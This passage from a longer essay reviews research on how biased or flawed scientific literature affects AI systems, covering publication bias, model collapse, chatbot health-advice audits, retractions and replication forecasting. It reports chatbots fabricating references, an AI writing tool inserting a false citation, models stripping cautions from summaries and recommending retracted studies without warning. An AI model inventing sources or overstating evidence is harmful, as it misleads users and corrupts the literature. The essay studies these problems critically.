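Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on how misleading a literature is for an AI system that uses it. The "null result gap", written Δ, is the difference between how often a literature presents its hypotheses as successful and how often they are true:

Δ = share presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful and uses 36% as the share that replicate, which gives a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies, and it counts the repeats that found statistically significant results. The New York Times (2026) gives 39% for the same project because it counts the studies that the replication teams themselves judged to have replicated.

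The assumed 92% is reasonable, since SCORE examined every outcome in 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of claims had significant results. But using SCORE's figures for both terms would reduce the gap to about 0.40, even though most of SCORE's papers come from neighbouring fields with similar problems. The definition also equates "true" with "replicates", so the gap is too large if some claims that failed to replicate are true.

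Chauhan's estimate of 0.60 for drug discovery contains an error. The paper says that the drug company Amgen reported in 2012 that it had reproduced 11 of 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies. Errington and colleagues give Amgen's success rate as 11%, or about 6 of the 53. The error makes the literature look more reliable than Amgen found it to be, so correcting it would strengthen Chauhan's argument. The error also shows how easily a wrong number can enter a paper that a later model may learn from.

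Chauhan's more striking claim is that an "AI scientist", a system that proposes and tests hypotheses with little human help, could amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18. The system first retrieves papers, then a model writes a summary or hypothesis based on them, and then another model evaluates the result. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier for how much it favours positive evidence:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

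Nobody has measured these multipliers in an AI scientist. Chauhan chose them with related findings in mind, such as the tendency of language models to overgeneralise when they summarise research, and describes them as first-order estimates. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't show a reduction in bias, even if a stage such as a search for failed replications reduces it.

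The paper also defines the index in two inconsistent ways. At first it is the product of the three multipliers, 2.18, which doesn't measure how biased the literature was to begin with. A few lines later, Chauhan multiplies that product by the gap and gets 1.22 for psychology. That can't be a gap between two shares, which is never more than 1. Chauhan acknowledges that the index isn't a probability and interprets the figure as a sign that the system has "saturated".

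An AI scientist could widen psychology's gap only slightly, because the field's literature is already so positive. If the system presented every psychology hypothesis as successful, the gap would rise from 0.56 to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, an increase of 14%. It could still do harm in ways that the gap doesn't measure, for example by stating each claim more confidently or by producing many more papers.

All three of Chauhan's stages happen after training, so the index describes retrieval and what follows it rather than errors inherited from training data. Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for it in 2016, and a system that retrieved only earlier papers could still recommend research based on it. But the failed replication became famous, so the training data of most recent models probably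 covers it. Null results that nobody wrote up are a greater problem, because neither training nor retrieval can recover them.

### Do models absorb the bias?

The argument so far shows that a literature can mislead a model, but not that one has. Lee argues that published papers teach language models that most experiments succeed, so the models overestimate the chance of success. Lee acknowledges that this is untested and proposes giving several models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the outcomes, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. If Lee is right, the models will give the failed trials too high a chance of success.

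Lee would then add earlier trials to the prompt: only successes, only failures, both, or both with an explanation of each failure. Lee expects the predictions to get worse when the prompt includes only successes. Another proposal is to compare several medical fields and check whether models make larger errors in those with more publication bias. That comparison would come closest to showing whether weak evidence in a field causes worse errors.

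The result of a completed trial may already be in a model's training text, so researchers should use trials that ended after that text was collected. Optimism alone wouldn't show that publication bias was the cause, because models could have learned it from press releases or from post-training that rewards encouraging answers. The comparison between fields would help separate these causes, though fields differ in many other ways.

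Evidence from chemistry is more direct, because researchers can run a reaction and see whether it works. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied recipes for growing a family of crystals that contain metal oxides and amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. Chemists had many amines to choose from but kept using the same ones, so 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the reported crystals.

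To test whether the popular amines worked better, Jia and colleagues ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions. They found no relationship between an ingredient's popularity and success. They then trained models to predict which reactions would work. Models trained on a small set of random experiments did better than models trained on a larger set that chemists had chosen, because the chemists' selection was narrow and unrepresentative.

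In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues found a similar problem in Suzuki coupling, a much more heavily studied reaction that is a standard way to join two carbon-based molecules when making drugs. They trained many kinds of model on more than 10,000 published examples to choose the best solvent and base for a given pair of molecules. None of the models did significantly better than always suggesting whatever chemists had used most often.

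This is frequency matching with real scientific data. The models reproduced what chemists usually do, which the literature records well, but did not learn what works best. One possible cause is that the literature seldom reports alternatives that failed and has no results for those nobody tried. Beker and colleagues also list chemists' habits and which chemicals they had on the shelf as possible causes. These models learned from structured records of reactions, not prose, so a chatbot could behave differently.

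If missing failures cause part of the problem, adding them should help. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, which Lee cites as early evidence. They took a language model that predicts reaction products and used reinforcement learning to teach it from failed reactions as well as successful ones. The failures improved its predictions most when successes were scarce. In one controlled dataset, as few as 20 successful reactions were enough when combined with at least 40 times as many failures.

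A failed reaction is an unusually clear null result, since the chemist mixed known ingredients and did not get the expected product. A failed psychology study is more ambiguous because the hypothesis may be wrong, the sample may have been too small, or the questionnaire may have measured the wrong thing. Lee suggests labelling failures as flawed studies, sound studies that found nothing, or cases where nobody can tell which. The last group could be the largest in a field with weak evidence.

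### Invented references

Language models now also add errors to the literature that later models will learn from. When a model writes a scientific passage, it may invent a reference with a plausible title and date and real researchers as authors. If the user doesn't check it, the reference can end up in a published paper.

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of reference appears. They collected nearly 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and checked 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identification number. Software compared each reference with the official record for its number, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out mismatches that looked like formatting errors, such as a shortened title. They counted a remaining reference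 as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, two other large databases or Google Scholar.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the number is rising quickly:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Three human reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries, and their judgements imply that about 91% of the references the system called fabricated were fabricated. The audit did not measure how many fabrications it missed, but there may be many, because it skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed number, and an invented paper often won't have one.

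Practical Neurology notes that the audit can't show that AI caused the increase, because paper mills and deliberate misconduct also produce false references. But the timing points to AI. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools became common, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz recalls that an AI tool he was using to polish a paper inserted a false reference, which got past several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

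Few of these errors get corrected. Topaz told CBS News that none had been, while the University of Eastern Finland reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Other articles, including systematic reviews, have already cited some of the fabricated references. Systematic reviews gather all the studies on a question and often guide medical treatment.

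A model is unlikely to memorise most of the invented titles, because each one appears only once or a few times. But the invented studies share a slant towards positive findings. Topaz explains that the problem arises when an author states something as fact and asks an AI tool for a citation. The tool then supplies a study that supports the statement, and an author is unlikely to ask for one that found no effect. Fabricated references could therefore add to the existing excess of positive findings. The audit examined papers, not models, so we don't know whether any model has picked up this slant.

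### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Chauhan and Lee both cite a more general warning about machine-written text, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text and had it write a new training set. They trained the next model on that set, had it write another, and so on. Each generation predicted the original text less well, and the later ones produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

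When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of papers on a subject report a null result, and a model that matches this frequency writes 100 new papers. The chance that none of them reports a null result is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from those 100 papers, it may never learn that null results exist, and no later generation can recover them. Over many generations, such losses leave only the most common claims.

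But this setup discards all earlier text at each step, which real developers have no reason to do. Shumailov and colleagues also found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models got steadily worse when machine-written text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

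They also proved this for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the second batch makes up half of the total, the third batch a third, and so on, so each new batch adds less error than the last. The total error is at most about 1.64 times that of the first generation (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), however long the process continues.

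*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds, in a mathematical model, that if a fixed share of the data is machine-made and of lower quality, adding more data of the same mixture eventually stops reducing the error. This is compatible with the earlier result that the damage is limited, because models can stop getting worse and still improve less than they would with clean data. For developers who keep their old data, a slow loss of quality is a more realistic worry than collapse into nonsense.

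Keeping the original data also preserves its faults. If a model learns from our 85 positive papers, the share of true findings will stay at 47% however long we store them. The originals can also lose influence even if nobody deletes them. Suppose a field has 90 positive papers and 10 null ones, and AI tools help people write 900 more, all of them positive. The null papers' share of the literature falls from 10% to 1%, although nobody has run a new experiment.

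## Do chatbots give worse answers where the evidence is weak?

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), an audit by Tiller and colleagues in BMJ Open, found that chatbots gave worse answers about nutrition than about vaccines. This is what we would expect if models learn errors from a weak literature. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 health questions, ten in each of five fields, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Two experts in each field rated the answers. They judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

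According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary user without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The experts also looked for false balance, which means giving scientific and unscientific claims the same standing. For example, one question asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for cancer. Landymore reports in *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments* that the chatbots warned that such therapies are unproven but then gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and special diets the same consideration as chemotherapy.

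The results differed a lot between fields:

| Field | Mean z-score | Answers with no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 | about 75% |
| Cancer | −2.12 | about 75% |
| Stem cells | +1.25 | about 40% |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 | about 30% (with nutrition) |
| Nutrition | +4.35 | about 30% (with athletic performance) |

The z-score measures how far a field's results depart from what we would expect if problematic answers were equally common in every field, and a positive score means more problems than expected. The first three percentages are Landymore's approximate figures. The 30% follows from the total, since 126 of the 250 answers had no problem.

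The choice of chatbot mattered less. The share of problematic answers ranged from 40% for Gemini to 58% for Grok, but the differences in overall quality were not statistically significant. The chatbots sounded confident in every field and gave few caveats. They refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

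Tiller and colleagues think the training data is partly to blame. It includes question-and-answer forums and social media, and its scientific content is usually limited to papers that are free to read, which make up only 30% to 50% of published studies. They may be right, but they examined only the chatbots' answers, so they could not trace any error to its source.

### Other reasons for the gap

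Tiller and colleagues worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. Tiller told NBC News that people do ask such questions. For instance, someone who already believes that raw milk is healthy will probably phrase the question that way.

A leading question can produce a false answer even if the training data is faultless. In ScienceAlert, Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, describes a study in which researchers put made-up medical terms into their prompts. Chatbots readily repeated the terms and elaborated on them. The models can't have learned these terms in training, so the false information came from the prompts. If the audit's nutrition questions were more leading than its vaccine questions, that alone could have caused some of the gap.

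The chatbots also did worse on open-ended questions. The experts rated 32% of the answers to these highly problematic, compared with 7% of the answers to closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. Open-ended questions typically asked for a list, which gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake. If each item has a 95% chance of being sound, a list of ten is entirely sound only 60% of the time. A chatbot could therefore be fairly reliable on a subject and still produce a problematic answer to a question such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?"

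Ten questions are also a small sample of a field. The difference between 75% and 30% is four or five questions out of ten, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result a lot. Asking five chatbots adds less information than asking five independent sources, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, five answers to a question would count as about 2.3 independent ones, and the 50 answers in each field as about 23. Nobody has reported the actual correlation in this audit.

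Different experts rated the answers in each field. If the nutrition experts were stricter than the vaccine experts, the nutrition answers would look worse even if they were equally good. The rating criteria, which the researchers fixed in advance, should have reduced such differences but probably did not eliminate them, because deciding whether an answer could plausibly mislead someone takes some interpretation.

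Fields with weak evidence also tend to have heavy marketing. *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims* describes businesses that advertise unapproved stem-cell products directly to patients for uses that no convincing evidence supports. Companies advertise supplements and sports products in similar ways. A model could learn false claims from these advertisements even if every published study in the field were sound.

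The chatbots did best on vaccines, which also attract many false claims, so the amount of misinformation online can't be the whole explanation. But vaccine research is extensive, and health agencies have published many rebuttals of the common myths. Developers may also have worked harder on vaccine answers in post-training, because mistakes would embarrass them more. Comparing questions within a field would remove some of these complications. For example, the same nutrition experts could rate answers about taking folic acid in pregnancy, where the evidence is strong, and about eating an egg a day, where it is weak.

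A more basic limitation of the audit as a test of inheritance is that it used settled questions from fields that also contain many unsettled ones. BMJ Group describes the questions as clear and evidence-based, and the closed ones had answers that matched the scientific consensus. A chatbot that gets a settled nutrition question wrong has more likely picked up a popular myth than a mistake from the research literature.

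The literature itself may be wrong, as with the memory supplement whose published studies all exaggerate its effect. Experts who have read those studies would probably approve an answer that repeats the exaggeration. An audit that grades answers against expert consensus can find departures from that consensus, but it will miss any error that the model and the experts took from the same papers.

### Neutral questions and newer models

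Chatbots often do well when researchers ask neutrally about popular myths. In a 2023 study, *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, reviewers compared ChatGPT's answers with those on a myth-busting page from the US National Cancer Institute, without knowing which were which. They rated the institute's answers 100% accurate and ChatGPT's 96.9%. The study used only 13 questions, and ChatGPT may have learned the right answers from that page or copies of it. Still, ChatGPT gave the corrections even though its training data also contained the myths, and there is usually a lot of text debunking a well-known myth.

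*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* tested four chatbots, including ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on the vaccine against a virus that causes cervical cancer. Their answers were also good. No chatbot gave incorrect information about the vaccine, but some answers were incomplete or inconsistent, and some of the links were broken or irrelevant.

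In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which covers weight-loss operations, raters marked 5.4% of chatbots' answers as incorrect, compared with 17.3% of human experts' answers. Raters could mark an answer incorrect for leaving out key information, which may have counted against busy doctors who wrote short replies. The experts did worst on lifestyle advice, where 27% of their answers were incorrect. We would expect the evidence for lifestyle advice to be weaker than the evidence for the surgery itself, so a chatbot's poor answer on diet may reflect a question that specialists also find hard.

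All the companies in the BMJ Open audit have replaced the models that Tiller and colleagues tested. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between fields with 2026 models. Most recent studies cover one medical condition each and use their own questions and rating scales, so we can't compare their scores to see which fields get the worst answers.

Some chatbot abilities seem to have improved more than others. *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes* gave several chatbots 200 multiple-choice questions about diabetes in pregnancy. Accuracy was high, especially among the newer models, but the chatbots scored poorly on transparency. Multiple-choice questions need an agreed answer, so the improvement shows that newer models know the guidelines better, but not that they would handle a question better if the guidelines rested on poor studies.

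*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that invented references were still common in answers about rosacea, a skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful than giving correct ones but safer than giving false ones. The 2025 audit also found that no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts. The models did not inherit these errors, since they could not have read about papers that did not exist, and the errors are closer to the wrong birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory.

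The same rosacea paper cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who rated between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of chatbot answers to patients seeking medical advice as problematic. Those rates are lower than the 49.6% in the BMJ Open audit, as we might expect with less adversarial questions, but the models and criteria also differed.

Strong evidence doesn't guarantee good answers either. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* tested five chatbots on 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. The chatbots occasionally made mistakes about vaccines and infection control that could affect safety. Each chatbot answered each question only once, so the study can't show whether they would consistently repeat those mistakes.

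In the most recent of these studies, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 11 queries about a wrist injury from Google search data and submitted them unchanged to chatbots including ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The injury is a good test of caution because a scan can show damage unrelated to the patient's pain. The answers fell short on transparency and readability. But the study covered only one injury, so it offers no comparison with a field where the evidence is stronger.

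### Links to stem-cell clinics

When asked about stem-cell treatments, a chatbot can pass on bad information that it never learned. In Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), the health researcher Jeremy Snyder and his team report on six chatbots' answers to questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" Snyder says stem-cell research is promising but has not yet confirmed a benefit for any of these conditions.

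In the SFU study, researchers asked each chatbot 18 questions from each of five cities, for a total of 540 queries. HeadTopics' *SFU Study Reveals AI Chatbots Promote For-Profit Stem Cell Clinics* reports that every prompt told the chatbot to include sources with links. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and only 3.7% to governments and other public bodies.

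The chatbots differed far more in these links than they had in the quality of their answers in the BMJ Open audit. DeepSeek's figure in the first column was calculated from the audit's total and the other four scores.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers (BMJ Open audit) | Links to for-profit sellers (stem-cell study) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 58% | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT | 52% | 24% |
| Meta AI / Llama | 50% | 53% |
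| DeepSeek | 48% | 8% |
| Gemini | 40% | 28% |
| Claude | not tested | 4% |

Grok had the most problematic answers in the audit but almost never linked to a seller in the other study. The two studies used different questions and took place about a year apart, so their results are only roughly comparable. But companies train their models on much the same public web pages, so a belief learned from those pages should appear in most of the chatbots. The range from 0.8% to 53% looks more like the result of differences in how each chatbot searches and which results it uses.

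Some of the links also suggest retrieval. Of the links to for-profit businesses, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells, although none of the prompts mentioned it. Snyder's team believes that the clinics had created pages about stem cells to appear in search results for people looking for autism treatments. If so, the chatbots found these pages through search, as a person would.

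The published figures count the sources that chatbots cited, so they don't show how many answers were wrong. A chatbot could cite a private clinic's page while warning that the treatment is unproven, or use it only for a harmless definition. The figures also don't include a treatment with strong evidence for comparison, such as insulin for diabetes, so we can't tell whether weak evidence increased the share of commercial links.

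A developer could fix this by excluding commercial clinics from the search results, but the clinics' pages are public and can also enter the next model's training data. According to the study, such pages often exaggerate benefits, play down risks and borrow the language of research. A model that favours formal, scientific-sounding text would do little to filter them out.

### Papers that journals have retracted

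Retracted papers allow a cleaner test of training because a journal has publicly said that something is wrong with them. *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) covers 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online and had been retracted or seriously questioned. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

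The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each one was true. About two-thirds of the replies were positive. Not all of these were mistakes, because a journal may retract a paper for plagiarism or missing ethical approval even though its main claim is correct. But at least one claim the model endorsed had been known to be false for more than a decade.

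*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) directly tested whether models could identify retracted papers. Three offline models, which could not look anything up, wrongly described 82% to 88% of 161 retracted papers as not retracted. They rarely called a sound paper retracted, and the study concludes that when they did, the claim was unlikely to reflect a real error in the research.

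A model that had learned only how common retraction is would give roughly this result. Journals retract very few papers, so it would answer "not retracted" nearly every time, which is correct for almost all papers but wrong for the retracted ones. A model that had never seen the paper could give the same answer, so the test shows that the models have not learned of the retractions, but not that they treat the faulty findings as true. Thelwall and colleagues' questions about individual claims come closer to testing that.

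A chatbot with web access could check whether a paper has been retracted before recommending it, but it may not do so. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT in October 2026 whether there was trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT recommended a study by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell University food researcher, as the most relevant and described it as peer-reviewed. It did not mention that the journal had retracted the study in April 2017.

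McIntosh and Agrawal got a similar result when they asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy paper on TIGIT, a protein that helps regulate the immune system. It recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. These two examples don't show how common the problem is, because McIntosh and Agrawal don't report how many questions they asked or how often ChatGPT gave a suitable warning. They also don't report whether it searched the web. But the Wansink retraction was nine years old, so an early training cutoff doesn't explain why the model missed it.

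Human researchers miss retractions as well. Of the 94 citations to Wansink's soy paper, 19 came after the retraction, as did 60 of the 529 citations to the TIGIT paper. Future models may inherit errors from the papers that made those late citations.

These studies did not compare fields, but there is reason to expect a missed retraction to do more damage where other evidence is scarce. If a journal retracts one of fifty studies of a vaccine and the other forty-nine are good, a model that misses the retraction can still get the right answer from them. If the retracted paper was one of two on how a label changes the taste of soy, the model has only one other study to draw on.

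### Summaries that claim more than the study

A chatbot can also make weak evidence look stronger in a summary that is otherwise mostly accurate. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts. For example, a paper might report that a treatment reduced pain in the patients studied, while the summary states that the treatment reduces pain.

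Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, unlike in the diabetes exam. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by human writers, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The difference in how often it happened is smaller than that. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had contained one, the same odds ratio would imply about 55% of the models' summaries, which is less than three times as many.

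The paper being summarised was in the prompt and included the appropriate limits, but the model removed them. The confidence did not come from the paper, so this is not inheritance in the strict sense. A model may have learned to remove such limits from headlines and press releases in its training data, or from post-training in which people preferred simple, confident answers.

Dropping cautious wording does more harm in weak fields. Of the two invented fields in the previous section, the stronger had 94% of its positive findings true and the weaker had 47%. Suppose every paper in both fields says that a treatment "may" work, and a chatbot changes this to "works". Then 6% of its statements will be false in the strong field and 53% in the weak one. The chatbot's answers are much worse in the weak field even though it treats both fields the same way and has learned nothing false about either.

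*Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a systematic review of chatbots' advice on straightening teeth, also found this kind of error in real answers. Openly dangerous recommendations were uncommon, but several of the studies it covers reported omitted cautions, overgeneralisation and undue confidence. Some answers assumed without support that treatment would improve a patient's airway.

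## Can a model judge findings better than the sources it learned from?

A chatbot that drops a paper's cautions could also add cautions that the paper lacks. Its training data contains criticism as well as claims, and it has probably learned some statistics from textbooks. If a user says that a supplement improved one of ten kinds of memory in a study of 40 people, the model could work out that ten independent tests of a useless supplement would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Developers can also train a model on studies whose outcomes they know and reward it for correct judgements.

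The chess models described earlier outplayed the players they learned from because different players made different mistakes. When most sources share the same mistake, a model could still benefit from knowing about criticism, understanding study design and learning from outcomes.

### Measuring judgement

Researchers can test a model's judgement, including its calibration, by asking how likely each claim is to be true and then checking what happened.

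A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of a hundred claims and half of them hold. Each claim that holds adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each one that fails adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.41. If the model had assigned 50% every time, it would have scored 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

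A model that gives every claim a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated if half the claims are true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Researchers therefore also measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model that gives every true claim 12% and every false one 10% has a perfect AUROC, but its Brier score is 0.39 if half the claims are true.

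### Predicting which studies will replicate

The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that coordinates large replication projects, ran a public contest to test whether software could predict which findings would replicate. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten teams estimated the chance that each of 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The teams received the text of each claim, usually with an effect size and a p-value (a measure of how surprising the result would be if there were no effect). The outcomes came from SCORE, the replication programme described earlier, and were not yet public, so no model could have learned them in training.

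Every team in the first round did worse than a constant guess of 50%. The next two rounds went better:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | about 45 points | 32 points |

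Before the second round, the Center for Open Science released the first round's outcomes for teams to train on. This may explain much of the improvement, though seven new teams also joined and the others had time to refine their methods. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain it, because predictions were due in January 2026 and SCORE published its results in April.

The third round used studies of health behaviour instead of SCORE's claims. The teams could still separate stronger claims from weaker ones, but the claims they were most confident about replicated much less often than they predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests the teams may have expected the higher replication rates of earlier rounds to continue. With only 41 claims, some of the decline could also be due to chance.

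These predictions are not yet good enough to replace retesting. A preprint on the first two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, gives a median accuracy of 51% in the first and 63% in the second. People did better in SCORE's own forecasting exercises, where two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Those figures use whichever measure suited each method best, so the gap between people and software is only approximate.

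SCORE also commissioned three AI systems, described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). The developers designed them to predict how human experts would rate a claim. The systems' scores modestly resembled the experts' ratings but, unlike those ratings, did not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not.

Some other results are weaker than they look. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models simulate the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. Their best model reached an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that are found. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if "replicates"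 counts as the positive answer, a program that always gave it would score 78%. Other researchers had already repeated all 14 studies, so the results may also have been in the models' training data.

Predicting what a paper reports is also different from predicting what is true. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81.4% accuracy on a test called BrainBench, compared with 63.4% for human experts. In the invented field from earlier, a model that always predicted success would match every published result, although only 47% of those results are true. A model that has learned a literature's bias can therefore do very well on a test drawn from the same literature.

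### Forecasting the size of an effect

Preregistered trials provide a fairer test. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans for such trials and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the papers reporting the trials came out after the models' training data ended.

Vivalt also searched for earlier public reports of the same experiments and excluded any paper that had one. Vivalt asked the models to flag any results they remembered. They flagged some results from the excluded papers but none from the papers Vivalt kept. This is reassuring, but a model can use a remembered result without reporting it.

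GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies from person to person). Predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. The ranges tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict, so their width gave some indication of when a forecast was likely to be wrong.

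When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 higher on average. The forecasts were thus only slightly exaggerated, and random errors in them could also produce this result. If the models had simply learned the inflated effects in journals, their forecasts should have been far too large.

Economics may be a favourable case. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first selected, 37 used random assignment, so the models could have learned what to expect from earlier trials of the same kind. Few such trials exist for the long-term effects of diet. A model could accurately forecast what a diet study will report and still reproduce the study's bias.

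### Agreeing with systematic reviews

Doctors usually need a judgement on a whole set of studies. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes MedEvidence, a test built from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation whose reviews are widely respected. The researchers gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used and asked 284 questions, such as whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

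DeepSeek V3 did best, matching Cochrane's answer 62.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4.1. The models did best when the review had found a clear effect and worst when it had judged the effect uncertain. They also matched Cochrane more often when it had rated the evidence as more certain. Asking them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't change this pattern. Models with extra medical training usually did worse than the general models they came from.

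Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies. They note that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers decided whether a study agreed with the review by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. A study the model misread therefore counted as disagreeing, and if the model could get the right answer from each study separately, it was likely to get it from all of them together.

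The models also had less information than the reviewers. The researchers could provide the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and used abstracts for the rest. An abstract rarely mentions that a third of the participants dropped out or that the doctors knew who was getting the drug. Missing details like these may explain some of the models' apparent lack of scepticism.

The models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the reviews were published between 2014 and April 2024 and are free to read. If so, 62% could overstate how well they judged the studies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. MedEvidence mainly tests how a model weighs studies it is given, as it would with retrieval, so a wrong answer could come from poor reasoning about those studies rather than from an inherited belief.

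### Weighing biological evidence

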